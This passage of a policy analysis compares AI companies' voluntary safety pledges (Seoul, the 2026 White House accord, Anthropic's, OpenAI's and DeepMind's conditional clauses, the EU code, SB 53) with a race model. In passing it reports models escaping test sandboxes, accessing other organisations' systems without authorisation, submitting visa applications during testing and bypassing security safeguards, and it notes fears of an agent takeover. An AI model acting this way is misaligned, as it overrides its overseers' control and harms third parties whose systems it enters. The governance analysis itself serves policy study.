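### Disputes over broken promises

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without a model card, a document reporting a model's tests and limits. Google described the release as experimental and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

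OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The 2023 commitments cover only models more powerful than earlier ones, so that reason may be sufficient under them.

Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims about their own compliance. Meta cited its public releases about its models as evidence that it shared information, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the rewards covered its AI systems.

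Most of these disputes are about what a promise meant. In the race model, a developer is clearly either SAFE or UNSAFE, so it can be sanctioned immediately. A real company can argue that a release was only experimental or that a model was too weak for the pledge to apply. Anyone who wanted to penalize violations would first have to rewrite the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

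### The White House accord of 2026

By September 2026, three of the leading companies had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and further incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) uses the accord's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company heads agreed the accord at a White House lunch. Microsoft's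 Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The signers committed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
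- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They committed to the four layers, though their text leaves open whether these should later become law. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, quotes their view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A signer therefore cannot use a rival's refusal as a reason to stop applying the layers.

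The accord contains no penalties, and at first it had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects them to keep racing as fast as before.

Some supervision followed in October, when a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

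On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the latter date, which is a weaker promise. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

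None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so the accord has no record of compliance yet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the companies have a date for hiring auditors but the auditors have none for finishing their work. Gan adds that the results do not have to be published. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The concern is fair when a company hires the auditor that judges it, though Desai's firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules for auditors.

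### Which companies a pledge without penalties attracts

The three pledges share only their optional entry with the one that Han and colleagues modelled.

| Feature | Pledge in the model | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional force | In force only if all parties accept | No | No | No |
| Detection | Certain, after one round | Companies' own reports | Published frameworks and companies' own reports | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee |
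| Sanction | Loss of speed | None | None | None |
| Cost of agreeing | ε per round | Low: a three-page text | Moderate: a framework with risk limits | Low to sign, plus audits and some legal risk |

Signing a pledge that carries neither a condition nor a sanction does not change the payoffs of the race. The model therefore predicts unsafe development at any disaster risk (p_r) below 0.78, as it does without a pledge.

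The model does not predict whether unsafe developers will sign, because those that sign and cheat earn the same as those that openly take risks. In practice, signing may bring good publicity or reduce the pressure for regulation. Even a slight benefit would make signing and cheating more rewarding than openly taking risks, so the pledge would attract companies that did not intend to change their behavior.

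The record fits this prediction only in part. Companies signed readily in 2023 but could then show little about testing and security. Four of them, however, documented more than 70 per cent of what they had promised, which is more than one would expect from companies that meant to cheat. Documents are also poor evidence of what happens inside a company. OpenAI had the highest score for the period up to 2024. But according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

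Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment matches these pledges more closely than the race model does. Most players kept their pledge without a fine, but they had promised little more than they were already doing. Deutscher notes that the six companies had already put several of the accord's practices in place when they signed. The early signers of the 2023 commitments may likewise have promised what suited them. Such a company is not cheating, but its pledge does not make the race any safer.

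Companies can also hold back without a joint pledge. Rugaber and colleagues report that the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, so it would be wrong to credit the accord with that kind of restraint.

Incomplete membership also weakens the pledges. In a winner-takes-all race, a pledge has to bind every developer that could finish first. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, and no Chinese company signed either White House pledge. Because the signers' promises are unconditional, they cannot pressure the others to join by threatening to race.

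### The case for pledges without penalties

A pledge can be useful even if it does not stop a race by itself. Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as an early stage of regulation. Governments may write bad rules for a poorly understood technology, whereas companies can try out practices and show which work. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later formed the basis of federal rules.

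The 2023 commitments gave Wang and colleagues a written standard for judging companies, and Anthropic published a page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the 2026 accord included outside auditors and board committees. A pledge may also help companies expect restraint from one another, and the safe pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends on that expectation.

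Pledges can also gain legal force through negligence law, which lets people sue a company that harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argues that a precaution that starts as a voluntary commitment can become the industry's best practice and then the standard courts apply in a lawsuit. A company might be liable, for instance, if it carelessly developed a system that created a destructive computer worm, or if it left out reasonable safeguards against misuse.

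Negligence law does not depend on who signed, which strengthens this argument. If outside audits became normal practice, a court could hold their absence against Microsoft or Amazon as well. An industry also cannot protect itself by agreeing to do very little. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them at the time.

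However, damages come only after someone has suffered harm and proved what caused it. In the race model, a disaster takes everything an unsafe developer gained, so the developer would have little left to pay damages with. Negligence law therefore deters moderate harms better than catastrophes. It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a precise promise is easier to use against them in court.

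Pledges may also lay the groundwork for legislation. Two weeks before the accord, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The accord's four layers could help define those steps. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open.

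But a pledge can also replace legislation. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would neither limit AI development nor support calls for "guardrails". The companies that signed in 2023 expected regulation to eventually replace their commitments. More than three years later, the accord still left federal legislation for later.

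Wildeford also doubts that AI leaves enough time for the usual progression from pledge to law. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, and its accidents were local. Until a pledge becomes law, a company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

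### Competition law as a cost of agreeing

Rivals that agree on how to develop their products may break competition law. In the United States, a company that loses such a case to private plaintiffs normally has to pay three times the damage it caused. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's concern that the accord's regular meetings on standards could create this risk.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. US courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal, but they judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this rule to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. An agreement on audits or security tests should therefore carry only a modest risk. An agreement to slow down is riskier because it delays better products, and a joint refusal to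 deal with a company that broke the pledge might count as an illegal boycott.

Competition law thus gives companies a reason to prefer the weakest kind of pledge, because a promise each company makes on its own carries less legal risk than a contract under which each holds back only if its rivals do. In Han and colleagues' model, however, the conditional contract is the one that works.

The race model gives a rough estimate of how much legal risk a company would accept and still sign a pledge. At p_r = 0.6, a signer can bear a cost of up to 20.2 per round, or about a fifth of the whole prize over the race. A company that expected a one-in-ten chance of losing a lawsuit would therefore sign unless the damages exceeded about twice the prize. At p_r = 0.4, with the same chance of losing, damages of about half the prize would deter it. These limits assume that only a pledge in force creates the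 risk. They fall by half if proposing a pledge exposes a company to the same cost, which it could, because plaintiffs can use records of negotiations as evidence.

Government encouragement alone can reduce this risk but not remove it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. That may make a federal case against the signers less likely, but private plaintiffs could still sue. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that federal officials' tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme gave the companies no immunity. Firm protection for a pledge on speed would require Congress to pass an exemption. Gan's model supports treating such a pledge differently from an agreement on prices or output, but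 it does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

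## Company promises tied to rivals' conduct or backed by law

The joint pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026 lacked the two features that make a pledge work in the race model: a condition on what rivals do and a penalty for cheating. Some companies have written conditions on rivals' conduct into their own safety frameworks. The European Union and California have passed laws that let them fine companies over safety.

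### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

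Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of the stricter precautions that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

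Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

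Three commitments now depend on competitors.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
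| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due largely to automated research. The first two commitments do not cover weaker models. Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, without committing the company to do so.

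In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

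Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some precautions have much less value to society if only one company takes them. Guarding model weights is an example, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

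### How these clauses differ from the pledge in the model

A signer in Han and colleagues' model acts SAFE only with other signers, so it does not lose the race to a rival that refuses to sign. The companies' clauses have the same purpose, but OpenAI's would protect it only if finishing second is also worth something. In a winner-takes-all race, a company that is slower because it stays even slightly more careful than an unsafe rival gets nothing.

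The model's pledge also starts for everyone at once. When two companies each promise to be careful if the other is, both can cut corners without breaking their promises, and neither has to go first. Anthropic's second commitment has this weakness, because it applies only after every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety. A common start date would solve the problem, but a company cannot set one by itself.

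Getting evidence about competitors is another obstacle. In the model, each developer knows whether its rival has signed, but Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. If it had four competitors, all careful, and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have to match them only 41 per cent of the time.

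Conditional clauses can also spread unsafe conduct. If one of five developers is unsafe at p_r = 0.6 and the other four stay safe, the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent. If the other four respond by dropping their precautions, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 99 per cent, assuming independent risks. Wrongly judging a rival unsafe could have the same effect. Five developers that all watch one another make 20 judgements. If each judgement has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding a careful rival unsafe, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33 per cent.

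OpenAI's conditions limit this danger. The company has to confirm the change before it reacts, and two companies that each promise to stay more careful than the other cannot lead each other to lower their standards. Only a company without such a promise can start the decline, and the others would remain more careful than that company.

A company can also excuse its own risk by pointing to everyone else's. If five developers each run an independent 20 per cent risk of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 67 per cent. If one withdraws, the total falls only to 59 per cent, so each can truthfully argue that it adds just 8 percentage points. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis" and allows it, but requires the company to acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, describe how its models and precautions compare with competitors', and list what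 it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules make the argument easier to criticise, but only Anthropic's own governance can reject it.

The commitment for a company in the lead is the most demanding. It resembles the safe strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leader stops while its rival catches up. But the commitment may rarely apply. Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a comparable model.

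### The debate on pacing in 2026

Until the middle of 2026, these clauses mostly concerned safeguards. The debate then turned to "pacing": slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but does not ask any company to slow down on its own.

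The following month, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety because one of its own unreleased models had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

In September, Amodei argued for pacing AI development. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one behind a recent incident at OpenAI could be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

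Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support.

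According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Altman accepted that shifting focus to safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). None of the three made a pledge, since their support came with no date, limit or condition.

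The first step had more effect. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord later that month committed six companies to independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei calls the spread of good practice a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

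In the race model, such benefits would raise the payoff from SAFE. At p_r = 0.6, a developer with a safe rival would stay safe if its reputation were worth about 10 per round, or a tenth of the prize over the whole race. With an unsafe rival, it would need about 30 per round. Recruits and customers might provide the first amount, but the second would be a lot to expect of them. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sets its example by staying at the front of the race, which also pushes others to go faster.

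### Anthropic's delay and the time it buys

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams working on model capabilities to projects such as alignment.

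No rival announced a matching delay in the days that followed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

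Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model separately for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The estimates for waiting periods assume that the periods stay in place while AI takes over more and more of AI research.

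| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
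| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The figure of 2 to 3 days is a median, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is slightly too low. Delaying pretraining has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period has more effect, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Even the largest estimate is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

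The small effect also suggests that Anthropic gives up little by delaying pretraining. With Gan's illustrative numbers for three companies, finishing a month later costs a company about 2.75 per cent of its expected earnings. A six-week setback would therefore cost about 4 per cent, and one of 2 to 3 days about 0.2 per cent. The transfer of 100 people may well be the larger sacrifice. Rivals can learn little from the pretraining delay alone about how far Anthropic would go to slow the race.

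They also cannot easily check it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could give a better answer if Anthropic let them publish it.

### The European code of practice

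Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

The European Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as an optional way for companies to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in a written framework and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. This promise has no general exception for cases where rivals are careless, so it is stricter in form than the companies' own conditional clauses.

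Twenty-six companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese company had signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

An open risk-taker in the race model owes nothing and can race freely, but Meta still has every duty under the Act. By refusing to sign, it gave up only the simplest way to prove that it complies. Signers get more legal certainty and less paperwork, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signers do not need to threaten a race to restrain Meta, because the law already applies to it. But developers lose the main advantage of an optional pledge, which is that they can refuse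 it when the risk is low and safety is not in their joint interest. The threshold of 10^25 operations only partly makes up for this, since it measures a model's size and not its danger.

The Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the two-developer race at p_r = 0.6, a penalty that is certain but comes after the race has to take about 7 per cent of the prize to deter cheating. The maximum fine would reach that level only if the prize were worth less than about five months' turnover. The Commission can also restrict an AI model or have it withdrawn from the European market. This is closer to the sanction in the evolutionary model because it takes away part of the winner's prize, though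 the company could still sell elsewhere.

### California's SB 53 and similar laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

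The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its framework. This makes a corporate promise something like the binding pledge in the model, except that a large developer must make one and decides for itself what to promise.

In Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment, players who faced a fine for breaking a pledge kept it more often but promised less, which suggests that companies may respond to that choice in the same way. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. This fits the pattern, but the timing doesn't prove that the law caused the change, and the company gave competition as its reason. Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its main safety policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

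An early dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Such an accusation is hard to settle when the company wrote the text it must obey.

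The fine is too small to stop a race. By the same 7 per cent rule, a single fine of $1 million would deter cheating only if the prize were worth less than about $15 million. Every company covered by the law's main duties has annual revenue many times larger than that. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may matter more to these companies than the fine.

SB 53 could still support a conditional pledge. Each large developer could publish a framework promising to keep to certain limits as long as every rival published and kept to the same ones. If one broke its promise while the others kept theirs, the attorney general could sue it. The developers would not need a contract with one another, which might reduce the antitrust risk, although agreeing on the wording could still draw scrutiny. For this to work, the state would have to impose much larger fines and make withdrawal harder, since a company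 can now change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state also cannot punish a company for breaking its framework if it relaxes its safeguards under a clause such as OpenAI's, because the framework allows it to do so.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

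Federal policy has been weaker. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but companies can decline (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Lotz describes a continuing argument in Washington over whether a federal law should override the states' rules. Amodei wants such a law to set a minimum that states can exceed. His outline would let the government block a model's release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. It would also make the waiting period compulsory, so no U.S. frontier company would lose ground to another by observing it.
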